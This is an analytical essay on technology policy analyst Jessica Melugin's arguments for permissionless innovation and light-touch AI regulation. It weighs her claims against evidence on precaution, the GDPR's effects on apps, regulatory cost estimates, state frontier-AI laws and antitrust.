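# Jessica Melugin on permissionless innovation and light-touch AI governance

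## Who is Jessica Melugin, and what is permissionless innovation?

Jessica Melugin is an American technology policy analyst who argues for permissionless innovation in artificial intelligence. She made that case from 2023 to 2026 while at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation. Permissionless innovation means that, by default, anyone may build and sell a new technology without prior government approval, and society deals with problems as they appear. Its opposite is the precautionary principle, under which government restricts a technology until its developers show that it is acceptably safe. In AI policy, supporters of permissionless innovation usually favor light-touch governance, which has few AI-specific rules and relies on general law, markets and voluntary standards.

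Melugin has not set out her views on AI in a single treatise, so readers have to piece them together from op-eds, congressional testimony, institutional comments and radio interviews. Some of these are much better evidence of her own views than others.

### From antitrust to AI

Melugin came to AI through competition law and internet policy. She studied government and art history at Claremont McKenna College in California and wrote her honors thesis on American antitrust law and the Microsoft trial. FEE's *Jessica Melugin*, an older author biography from the Foundation for Economic Education, gives her title as associate director of CEI's Center for Technology & Innovation. It lists her subjects as electronic commerce, internet taxation, antitrust and net neutrality (rules that stop internet providers from favoring some traffic over others), but not AI. A later biography, ITIF's *Jessica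 Melugin*, includes AI and gives her title as the center's director. It comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that had her on panels about the government's antitrust case against Meta in 2025.

Her longer studies for CEI belong to the older field. One, *M&As Are A-Okay*, addresses the concern that big technology firms buy small ones to eliminate future rivals. Another deals with whether social media companies should have to serve all comers, as railroads do. Her work on AI reflects the same interests. In 2025 she testified about AI before the House of Representatives subcommittee that handles antitrust, and the Civitas Institute's *Jessica Melugin* lists her article from that July, *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge*.

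By 25 November 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) had changed Melugin's staff page to read that she "was the director" of the center. The page lists no departure date or later post. She still held the title in June 2026, when she appeared on the radio program Chicago's Morning Answer. CEI also issued a statement by her on the day the House passed the KIDS Act, a child-safety bill for online services. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce dates that vote to 29 June.

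### What CEI is

Fred Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. CEI describes itself as a "free market organization" and a non-profit devoted to limited government, free enterprise and individual liberty. It says the overarching goal of Melugin's center is to persuade the public that innovation tends to make the world safer and happier, and that government regulation tends to do the opposite. The center's work on any one technology is therefore likely to start from that general view of regulation. Melugin's arguments can still be right, but CEI's agreement adds little independent support for them.

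Public records only partly show who funds CEI. Cause IQ, a company that compiles data on American non-profits, lists more than fifty grants to CEI. The first three it names are $2,708,650 from DonorsTrust, $1,477,000 from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program and $500,000 from the Searle Freedom Trust. DonorsTrust and Vanguard Charitable both run donor-advised funds, whose donors recommend where their money should go and can stay anonymous. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose money funded those two grants, or whether any of it came from technology companies. CEI's board also has ties to these funders. Its chair, Richard Tren, was a program officer at Searle until December 2025, and Roger Ream, another member, sits on the board of Donors Capital Fund, a DonorsTrust affiliate.

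### Where the two defaults come from

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank in Washington, contrasted permissionless innovation with the precautionary principle in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) applied the contrast to AI, writing that policymakers must choose one of the two as the general default for most algorithmic systems. Under permissionless innovation, the law treats a new AI product as innocent until proven guilty. The precautionary principle reverses that presumption, applying what he calls "a legal standard generally shunned as unfair to individuals".

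The argument relies heavily on the courtroom comparison, perhaps too heavily. Courts presume people innocent because punishing an innocent person is a grave wrong. Keeping a product off the market for a year may do serious harm, but it is a different sort of wrong, and no new medicine in the United States is presumed safe. The comparison is still apt in one respect, because the dispute is about the burden of proof. Someone has to act while the evidence is thin, and the default determines who must produce the evidence.

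Permissionless innovation is also only a default. Thierer writes that innovators should be "mostly" at liberty to create new things, and he accepts that some AI risks will need safeguards. He prefers *ex post* rules, which apply after a product is released or has done harm, as a lawsuit does. A precautionary regime relies mainly on *ex ante* rules, which apply before release.

Thierer's evidence comes largely from the history of American communications. For most of the twentieth century, regulators controlled telephones and broadcasting through operating licenses, price controls and limits on which lines of business a company could enter. He says the public got little in return. The telephone monopoly offered its customers minor improvements, such as a longer cord or a handset in a new color. In the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) steered television licenses toward local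 stations, which kept DuMont, an aspiring national network, from growing. Viewers waited some thirty years for Fox to become the fourth national network. Computing, by contrast, was "born free", as he puts it. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no license to sell a new computer or program, and the common law and general consumer protection law applied to them as to anyone else. In the 1990s the Clinton administration extended that approach to the internet, and an enormous industry grew up under it.

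The history is good evidence that approval rules can shelter established firms from new rivals, which is a danger for any AI licensing scheme. It is weaker evidence that a technology does best without prior review, because broadcasting and telephones differed from software in other ways too. Broadcasters shared a limited set of frequencies, and the telephone company was a monopoly that, by Thierer's own account, regulators had helped to create. A faulty program on a home computer in 1980 could also do very little damage to anyone who had not bought it.

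Thierer has since turned to the question of which government should set the default. Thierer (2025) urged Congress in testimony to write a national policy framework for AI promptly. In separate testimony, he asked whether AI would be born free or inside "a regulatory cage", and called for a "learning period moratorium" to hold back what he regards as excessive state regulation. An advocate of permissionless innovation may therefore support substantial federal action, as long as it keeps the default in place.

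### One product under each default

Prior approval for AI is under discussion in Washington. Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University, tracks bills in Congress on generative AI. In *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI*, Lenhart (2023) describes the idea of an "FDA for AI", a new agency with power to grant licenses, certificates and pre-approvals. It would be modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new medicine before anyone may sell it. Supporters, by her account, think technology changes so quickly that only a standing body of experts can keep the rules up to date. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, which disapproves of the idea, recounts a hearing where senators floated a licensing regime for powerful AI systems and several witnesses at least partly embraced it.

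Suppose a company has built a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and doses, but the chatbot sometimes recommends twice the safe amount of one common painkiller.

Under permissionless innovation, the company tests the chatbot as much as it sees fit and releases it this month. Some users follow the bad advice and fall ill. They can sue, hospitals can drop the product, and a consumer protection agency can pursue the company if its advertising overstated the chatbot's accuracy. Having learned of the flaw from real use, the company can correct it within days. Meanwhile, many other people have received sound advice in the middle of the night from a product that would still be under review in a slower system.

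Under the precautionary principle, the company first goes to an agency and hands over its test results, including how often the chatbot gets doses wrong and what it does when a user describes an emergency. The agency can approve the product, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Its reviewers may catch the painkiller error before any patient sees it, or they may miss it, since they can only test for what they think of. Either way, patients who would have had good advice go without it during the review, and a small firm that cannot afford the process may never apply.

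A mistake under the first default harms the users who run into the flaw, while a mistake under the second harms people who would have gained from a product they never got. The second group is much harder to count, because nobody can identify the people a chatbot would have helped if it had been released.

American law already mixes the two approaches. The FDA reviews some diagnostic software before sale, while a general-purpose chatbot that can discuss the same symptoms reaches the public without such review. The practical dispute is over which products should need review before release and how to treat products nobody has classified yet.

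### The case for precaution

Thierer warns of "unlawfulness by default", a phrase he takes from the law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, who proposed the rule in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022). They would require developers of some AI systems to show, before deployment, that a system is accurate, secure and free of unlawful discrimination. The reasoning behind such a rule is strong. The company knows how it built and tested its product, and it profits from the release. A person harmed by the product may not even know that an algorithm was involved, let alone be able to prove in court what went wrong. If injured people bear the burden of proof, much of the harm will never reach court.

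A second argument concerns harm that cannot be undone. Governments at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version of the principle is milder than the one Thierer describes, because nobody has to prove a product harmless. It is also harder to rebut, since a lawsuit after the event is worth little if the damage is permanent or there are too many victims to compensate.

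### Her texts on AI

Melugin's main writings and appearances on AI are these:

- **25 August 2023:** *We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation*, an op-ed for Fox News.
- **9 November 2023:** *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators*, an article in *National Review* on President Biden's executive order on AI.
- **January 2025:** the AI chapter of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* (2025), CEI's agenda for the new Congress.
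- **2 April 2025:** testimony at a hearing on innovation and competition, which the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announces with its list of witnesses.
- **2025:** CEI's comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on regulatory reform and AI.
- **Undated:** *How AI is already improving lives*, an op-ed in *The Modesto Bee* with Jeremy Nighohossian, a CEI economist, which appears in the list of works on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Jessica Melugin*.
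- **2025 to June 2026:** interviews on Chicago's Morning Answer about the White House AI plan, President Trump's order against state AI laws and Senator Josh Hawley's call for binding rules.

The Fox News and *National Review* pieces and the House testimony are the best evidence of Melugin's own views, because they appeared under her name alone. Her op-ed with Nighohossian also reflects her views, though she shares the byline.

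CEI names two experts for the agenda chapter, Melugin and James Broughel, who was then a senior fellow and wrote a framework for AI governance. Readers can't tell which of them was responsible for a given sentence, but the chapter is good evidence of a position Melugin was willing to be associated with. The comments to the White House are weaker evidence of her own views because CEI filed them as an institution and disclaimed individual views, although it lists them among her work.

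The radio material needs the most care because the station publishes summaries that are mostly paraphrase, with an occasional quotation, and contain mistakes. In the summary about the White House plan, Melugin contrasts the Trump administration's new approach with "the administration's earlier executive order", which she considers fear-driven. She almost certainly meant Biden's order, which she had attacked in *National Review*. The summaries show which subjects she discussed and roughly which side she took, but they aren't reliable enough to support an argument that depends on her exact words.

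Melugin uses the phrase "permissionless innovation" in her *National Review* article, where she calls it a "long and successful tradition" of the United States and predicts that Biden's order will thwart it. The phrase isn't in any of the three radio summaries, but she may have used it on air, since summaries don't always keep a speaker's wording. In the same article, she separates "obvious national-security risks" from the rest of her complaint, so like Thierer, she is defending a default that has exceptions.

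## Why does she want proof of harm before regulation?

Melugin puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a rule. She gives her reasons in the Fox News and *National Review* pieces of 2023, though neither sets them out formally. Put in order, they run like this:

1. Regulators cannot foresee how people will use a fast-changing technology or where it will go wrong.
2. Trial and error in the market uncovers both.
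3. Every rule gives up some of the benefits the technology would have brought.
4. Government should therefore regulate only after someone has demonstrated a market failure and shown that the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

Melugin wrote for Fox News that it is "imperative to prove actual market failure before regulating". A market failure occurs when voluntary exchange gives a worse result than could be achieved, for example because it harms people outside the exchange.

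### What regulators cannot know

The first two premises come from the knowledge problem, which the economist Friedrich Hayek described in a 1945 essay, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge needed to direct an economy is dispersed among many people and that no central authority can gather it. Much of it is local and short-lived, like a shipper's knowledge that a boat will sail half empty. Prices convey enough of it for people elsewhere to respond. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, without needing to know about the mine.

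Melugin applies this to AI in the *National Review* article. She calls the officials who were to set standards under President Biden's order "poor substitutes for a decentralized knowledge of market forces". She grants that some of the order's concerns may turn out to be valid, but argues that rules weaken the market forces that would otherwise deal with unforeseen problems. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson makes the same case at greater length in *Law Proofing the Future*, where he writes that legislators who act early end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized".

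The argument is strong when applied to uses, because no agency could have listed in advance what people would do with a chatbot. It is weaker when applied to harm, because prices reflect a harm only if the people who suffer it are part of the exchange. If a swindler uses a voice-cloning program to rob someone's grandmother, sales don't fall, because the swindler is satisfied with the program and the grandmother never bought it. The developer may also know of faults in the program that buyers and officials don't. Hayek's reasoning therefore counts heavily against a rule that dictates how to design a product, but much less against one that makes a company publish its test results.

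### Trade-offs and the two tests

For the third premise, Melugin quotes the economist Thomas Sowell: "There are no solutions. There are only trade-offs." A rule that prevents some harm also has the drawback of preventing some good. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Levine (2025) identifies the short-run losses as the cost of administering the rule plus the output that firms forgo, and the long-run losses as the products that never appear.

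Sowell's maxim applies to inaction too, since leaving a technology alone is also a trade-off. It gives lawmakers a reason to weigh both sides, but no way to choose between them when the evidence is thin. Melugin favors the market in that case because she thinks healthier and wealthier societies adapt better to whatever goes wrong. On this view, growth is itself a safety measure, and a rule that slows it leaves people less able to cope with the next problem. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a similar argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The argument is a serious one for ordinary risks, but it depends on the damage being small enough to recover from.

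Her conclusion tests a proposed law by whether it addresses a market failure and whether it would save more than it costs. A proposal can pass one test and fail the other. Spam is a market failure because senders don't compensate recipients for their time, but a law against it might still cost more than it saves. She also wants lawmakers to consider how likely a law is to solve the problem.

Melugin's first test requires an "actual" market failure, and she writes that only letting AI evolve can reveal a real one. Yet economists often identify market failures from incentives, before anyone has measured the harm. A factory that pays nothing for dumping waste in a river has too little reason to stop, and that is clear before any fish die. Proving market failure is therefore easier than proving harm, but Melugin treats them as the same standard, which turns an ordinary cost-benefit test into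 a policy of waiting for harm.

### The four-step test, tried on mandatory testing

The AI chapter of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's 2025 agenda turns the idea into a procedure. Whoever proposes a rule should:

1. demonstrate that a problem exists;
2. define the desired outcome;
3. identify alternative solutions;
4. rank the alternatives by cost-effectiveness and net benefit to society.

One proposal is to require testing of highly capable models before release. In *National Review*, Melugin objected that Biden's order might impose this requirement without a vote, and said that if anyone were to impose it, it should be Congress.

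The agenda's first step requires "an actual, measurable problem." If that means recorded injuries, a rule requiring tests can pass only after the kind of event it is meant to prevent. If a laboratory result counts, such as a model breaking into a well-defended computer network during a trial, the rule can pass earlier. The chapter doesn't specify whether such a result would count.

The second step is useful because it requires a specific goal. "Safe AI" is too vague to measure, but a tester can check a goal like "no company releases a model that lets a novice break into a hospital's network." The alternatives at the third step include relying on lawsuits, encouraging voluntary tests, requiring companies to publish their results, and requiring outside testers.

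The fourth step requires numbers, and the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $20 billion of damage, any given release has a 1 percent chance of being that dangerous, and testing would catch half of such cases. The expected benefit of testing is then 0.5 × 0.01 × $20 billion, or $100 million per release. If the tests cost $10 million and the delay costs users $50 million, the benefit is well above the $60 million total cost. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the benefit drops to $10 million, far below the cost. The break-even point is 0.6 percent, and nobody can measure the chance of a rare event in a new technology that precisely.

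When that number is unknown, the procedure cannot rank the options, and the rule is rejected for lack of "strong empirical evidence." A sensible cost-benefit analysis would also count the information gained from testing, since tests are one of the few ways to learn the number.

The agenda doesn't follow its own procedure either. Its next paragraph tells Congress to resist mandatory pre-approval of AI models, but doesn't rank pre-approval against anything else. The agenda doesn't rule out a duty to test and publish, which wouldn't be pre-approval if no official could block the release.

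### The benefits she says are at stake

In a 2026 op-ed, Nighohossian and Melugin argue that public debate has neglected the case for AI. Their main examples are medical. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, speeds up the early stages of drug research. Software takes over radiologists' paperwork and helps them spot abnormalities sooner. They also mention transcription for deaf people and image descriptions for blind people, and they expect AI agents to help businesses too small to hire someone to build a website or design a logo.

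Several of the op-ed's facts check out. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, did foresee the end of radiology, saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The claim that leading models double their capabilities every four months is roughly right for one measure. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of software tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months.

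Other claims are less well supported. The op-ed cites a Mayo Clinic system that detects cancer "up to three years" earlier, but gives neither the type of cancer nor the rate of false alarms. Better protein predictions don't by themselves bring "more medicines at lower cost", because human trials take up much of the time and money in drug development. Kerosene had replaced most whale oil before electric light arrived.

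Radiology is an awkward example for Melugin because the AI field she cites as a success grew under a form of prior approval. The FDA reviews much of this software before sale, and radiology products make up most of the AI-enabled medical devices on its list. That review is often lighter than the review of a new drug, but it may still have kept out useful products that nobody can now identify.

The op-ed also says that the effects of broad new technologies are notoriously hard to anticipate, noting that few people foresaw the app economy when the iPhone came out. That supports her first premise, but it should make her forecasts of AI's benefits as uncertain as others' forecasts of its dangers.

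### Does regulation explain Europe's lag?

Melugin's favorite evidence is a comparison with Europe. In 2023 she credited America's light-touch approach with giving it eight of the world's ten largest technology companies, while the European Union had none. She repeated the figures in her April 2025 testimony to Congress, published by CEI as *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, and specified that she was ranking companies by market capitalization, the total value of their shares. The figures were right that spring if Tesla is classed as a technology company, and the other two companies in the top ten were TSMC of Taiwan and Tencent of China.

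Such rankings move with the stock market, but broader measures show the same gap. European companies account for less than 4 percent of the value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent, according to *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024). Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, agrees that Europe is behind but disputes that regulation is the reason.

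Part of Bradford's case is about timing. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe had few digital rules. Europe's 2000 law on the liability of online platforms closely resembled the American one. Yet Europe produced no equivalent of Google in those years. Bradford instead blames a market split among 24 official languages and many national laws, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy rules that punish failure, and immigration policies that do little to attract foreign talent. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, she adds rigid labor markets.

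The timing argument is incomplete, because Europe had a data protection directive from 1995. Bradford quotes the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who thinks that strict worldwide application of that directive might have deprived the world of Facebook, Gmail and Amazon. Bradford's list of causes also gives Melugin some support, because bankruptcy rules, employment rules and 27 sets of tax procedures are all laws that a free-market economist would readily blame. Bradford does undermine the narrower claim that *digital* regulation caused the gap, which is the claim that matters for AI rules.

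ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favors open markets, takes the opposite view. ECIPE's *The Future of European Digital Competitiveness* counts nearly 100 EU laws focused on technology and calls digital regulation a key factor holding back Europe's use of digital tools, though it ranks weak investment first. Comparing two continents cannot settle this because they differ in too many ways, so evidence about a single law is more informative.

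### The missing apps

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from mid-2016 to late 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing from the store each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. Over the following quarters, new apps arrived at a rate 47 percent lower than before.

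The economists then asked whether the missing apps would have been any good. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, and new apps' usage, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45 percent. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, higher costs would have deterred only the flops, and the number of hits would have held up. Using a model of how readily people swap one app for another, the study estimates a long-run loss of about a third in consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay.

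This is the best evidence for Melugin's third premise, that every rule means losing some benefits. If nobody can predict which entrants will succeed, a cost of entry keeps out those that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed.

The weak point is the claim that the law caused apps to disappear. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the same time. On one day in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, the store lost 116,654 apps. The total on Apple's store barely changed in the quarter when the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues concede that they have no proper control group, because apps from countries such as India and Japan disappeared at similar rates to European ones. They attribute this to the law's effect beyond Europe, but it could equally mean that something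 other than the law caused the losses.

This criticism applies less to the fall in new apps than to the wave of exits. Arrivals on Apple's store also halved by late 2018, which Google's cleanup cannot explain. The same economists surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in eleven said they had built an app but decided not to launch it because of the law. Bradford fairly objects that some of the missing apps were probably copies of existing ones, but that doesn't explain why the number of popular new apps fell nearly as much as the number of others.

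The study measures the law's costs and leaves policymakers to weigh them against privacy, which improved somewhat. The share of new apps requesting at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from roughly half before the law to 44 percent afterwards, partly because of an existing trend. The lesson for AI depends on whom a rule covers. App developers are often tiny, and a modest legal bill can end a project. An AI law that covered every business using a chatbot could have a similar effect, but the few companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, could afford a testing duty that applied only to them.

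### The $1.927 trillion figure

Melugin cites an estimate that regulation already costs $1.927 trillion a year, or 8 percent of GDP. The estimate comes from *Ten Thousand Commandments*, an annual survey by her CEI colleague Clyde Wayne Crews. There is no current official total to check it against, since the government last produced one in 2002, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2023* (Crews, 2023). That edition raised the estimate to $1.939 trillion in a chapter that calls these costs "unknowable". Crews adds up partial figures, largely from government sources, and presents the total as a minimum because agencies have never estimated the cost of many of their rules.

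The estimate has kept rising. The 2026 edition puts it at $2.153 trillion, as Reason's *Federal Regulatory Compliance Costs $2 Trillion Annually* (2026) reports.

Economists' main objection to totals like this is that they leave out benefits. A rule that costs $1 billion and prevents $5 billion of illness appears only as a $1 billion burden. The White House budget office, which reports to Congress on major rules for which agencies have estimated dollar values, has generally found that their benefits exceed their costs. The method is also fragile because it adds figures from different years and studies, each with its own errors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Ten Thousand Commandments 2024* put the total at $2.117 trillion, while a report for the National Association of Manufacturers put it at $3.079 trillion, about 45% more. Crews (2024) acknowledges in the institute's report that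 total costs "have not and cannot be truly calculated".

Melugin's own test is whether a particular rule is worth its cost. Even a perfect total of what all existing rules on food, banks and aircraft cost can't show whether an AI rule meets that test.

### Rivals abroad

Her last argument is that American limits bind only Americans. She wrote for Fox News that adversarial countries will not observe "whatever brakes are applied here." In *National Review* she compared AI rules to gun laws, which may shape what law-abiding citizens do but do less to stop people willing to get firearms by other means. In the same way, rules for American firms won't stop developers in China or Russia, and they may slow the firms that keep the United States ahead.

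The first half of this is plainly true of development, since Congress can't regulate a laboratory in Beijing. But Congress can regulate what that laboratory sells to Americans, just as the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based. Chinese firms are also less "unfettered" than she suggests. Since August 2023, China has required security assessments of many generative AI services open to the public. Those rules are largely about controlling political content, so they aren't evidence that China shares American safety concerns. Still, China's example shows that a country can restrict its AI companies and remain the main rival.

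The gun analogy also holds only if the other side gains from having no limits. A criminal gains when everyone else is unarmed, but a government gains nothing when its own AI system causes an accident, so both countries have a reason to want some of the same precautions.

Recent diplomacy partly supports this. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary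 Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, as it reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

The two governments have therefore agreed to talk, and to have a way to do so when something goes wrong. They have not announced limits on any model or a way to check whether the other side follows them. Melugin can still say that China has not accepted American limits on its AI development. She has less reason to treat that as permanent, and CEI's 2025 agenda would make it harder to change because it opposes an international AI body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors.

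## What would govern AI under her approach?

Melugin would rely mostly on existing law, such as general rules against fraud and other abuses, and on current agencies. She would also rely on companies' own safeguards and, where children are involved, on parents. The main new federal law she wants would displace most state AI rules.

### Agencies and laws already in place

In her 2023 Fox News op-ed, Melugin pointed out that the Federal Register, the government's official journal, listed 435 regulatory agencies. She found it "hard to fathom" that they lacked the authority to deal with whatever might go wrong, and doubted that one more agency could master a technology used in so many industries. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, Howell (2026) makes the related argument in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk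 in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it at the frontier developers.

The count proves little, since it includes bodies like the American Battle Monuments Commission, which looks after military cemeteries overseas. It matters more which agency has power over which problem, and the government has had trouble finding out. In 2019 President Trump told agencies to review their authority over AI, and the White House budget office later told them to identify the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services seems to have answered in detail, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The other agencies may still have the power they need, but Melugin can't be sure of that. Most agencies also oversee particular uses of AI rather than general-purpose models that nobody has yet applied to one.

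Her April 2025 testimony shows which laws she has in mind. According to the House Judiciary Committee's official transcript, she told Representative Lance Gooden that "price fixing is still price fixing", whether people do it in a smoky room or with an algorithm, and that fraud is illegal whatever the technology. She also left room for new law, telling Representative Ben Cline that Congress might consider privacy legislation as problems arise, and that it could revisit copyright, though she wasn't sure the time had come.

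Price fixing is a harder example than she made it sound, because the main American law against it requires an agreement between competitors. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who testified beside her, described competitors who use the same pricing software instead of meeting to set prices. The Justice Department had already sued RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents. Existing law covers such an arrangement if a court finds that it amounts to an agreement, but if each landlord only follows the software's advice, tenants may pay the same inflated rent with no violation to prosecute.

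### No license, no AI agency

The AI chapter of CEI's 2025 agenda opposes licensing because it would burden startups, smaller companies and open-source developers most. The chapter rejects a federal AI agency as a source of "bureaucratic meddling" and rejects an international regulator as a threat to American sovereignty. It asks Congress to praise companies for regulating themselves.

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) rejects licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, but still argues for a dedicated regulator to set and enforce standards. Such a regulator would not need the power to delay releases, and it could exempt startups. Melugin's doubt about expertise would remain, but it isn't obvious that dozens of agencies hiring a few AI specialists each would know more than one agency hiring many.

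President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 came closer to prior review than she liked. A joint task force uses classified criteria to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer those models for a 30-day confidential review at the Treasury Department, according to an opinion piece in Deseret News (2026). In CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, Melugin said the order "wisely stops short" of mandatory licensing but leaves "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach".

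She did not say how the overreach would happen. An opinion piece in RealClearMarkets (2026) offers one explanation, that voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice. A company that hopes for federal contracts, for example, may not feel free to skip the review. That is a fair worry, and secret criteria make it worse. But such reviews could also supply the evidence that the CEI agenda requires.

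### Fifty rulebooks, one or none

Melugin told Gooden that the biggest thing Congress could do would be to consider preempting state AI rules. Her case is partly constitutional, since much of the AI business crosses state lines and the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. She also said on Chicago's Morning Answer that "only the big guys can afford to comply with 50 different rulebooks". In a later interview she added that a company facing conflicting rules will tend to follow the strictest, so California or New York ends up setting policy for the country. CEI's comments to the White House, which she signed with her colleague Alex Reinauer, put the number of state AI bills enacted or pending at about 1,000.

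Most bills never become law, so that number overstates the burden. The constitutional argument shows that Congress may act, but not that it should. Until Congress acts, states have a good deal of room to regulate. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness* overstates the order's effect, since a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Melugin asked Congress to write the policy into law. On Chicago's Morning Answer she said the order left states their traditional authority over consumer protection, fraud, privacy and criminal misuse of AI. The order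 also called for a draft federal law that would spare state rules on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

States have kept passing AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises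 the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

New York and California have different reporting deadlines, but a company that reports within 72 hours meets both. Melugin is right that the stricter state then sets the national standard. But a startup with $5 million in revenue falls far below New York's threshold, so her point about small firms applies better to broad state laws, such as those on AI in hiring, which can cover ordinary employers.

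Congress has neither preempted these laws nor set its own standard. Bullis (2026) reports in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September. Three major proposals under consideration on 4 December run counter to Melugin's approach. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

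If Congress did as she asks and voided the three state laws without replacing them, developers would no longer face different deadlines for reporting incidents, because those states would no longer require reports. Melugin talks of a single federal framework, but she doesn't specify in her public statements what duties it would impose, and CEI advises Congress in its agenda to resist sweeping AI legislation. The cost of complying with fifty sets of rules is a good argument for a single set, but she needs a separate argument for having no rules.

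### Less antitrust

Melugin also wants some existing law, particularly antitrust, to be applied less. She devoted most of her April 2025 testimony to antitrust and called premature intervention one of the greatest threats to American competitiveness. She argued that enforcers can't foresee where a fast-moving market will go, citing a case against IBM that the government abandoned after 13 years and one against Microsoft that innovation largely overtook. She saw healthy competition in AI because OpenAI had risen from obscurity to lead the field and the big technology firms planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI that year. She thought entrenched monopolists would be unlikely to invest like that.

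She is particularly concerned with merger policy because many investors back startups in the hope that a large firm will buy them. In comments they both signed, she and Reinauer ask the government to review its 2023 merger guidelines, which lowered the market concentration at which officials presume a merger is harmful. Officials measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding up the results. Six firms with shares of 25, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 10 percent score 1,800. If the smallest merges with a firm that has 15 percent, the score rises to 2,100. Officials would presume this merger harmful under the 2023 guidelines, which set the threshold at 1,800, but not under the older ones, which set it at 2,500.

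Bedoya gave the subcommittee a counterexample. The FTC sued to stop the chipmaker Nvidia from buying the chip designer Arm, and the companies dropped the deal. Arm was worth $40 billion at the time of the deal and $114 billion on the morning of the hearing. The intervention plainly didn't ruin the company, but the increase doesn't prove that the FTC was right, because an AI boom would probably have lifted Arm's value anyway.

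Melugin can consistently rely on antitrust law while wanting officials to apply it narrowly, but this makes it less reassuring to be told that existing law will cope with AI. When the White House published its AI plan in 2025, she told CEI it was "smart" to review FTC actions that might undermine investment in AI. The FTC is also the main federal agency for consumer protection, which her approach depends on.

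### Are new liability claims welcome?

Lawsuits are very important to anyone who wants to address harm after it happens. In 2026 a California court tried the claim of a young woman, K.G.M., who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety. Melugin attacked the case in a *National Review* article, part of which CEI republished as *Chasing Platforms Instead of Ambulances*.

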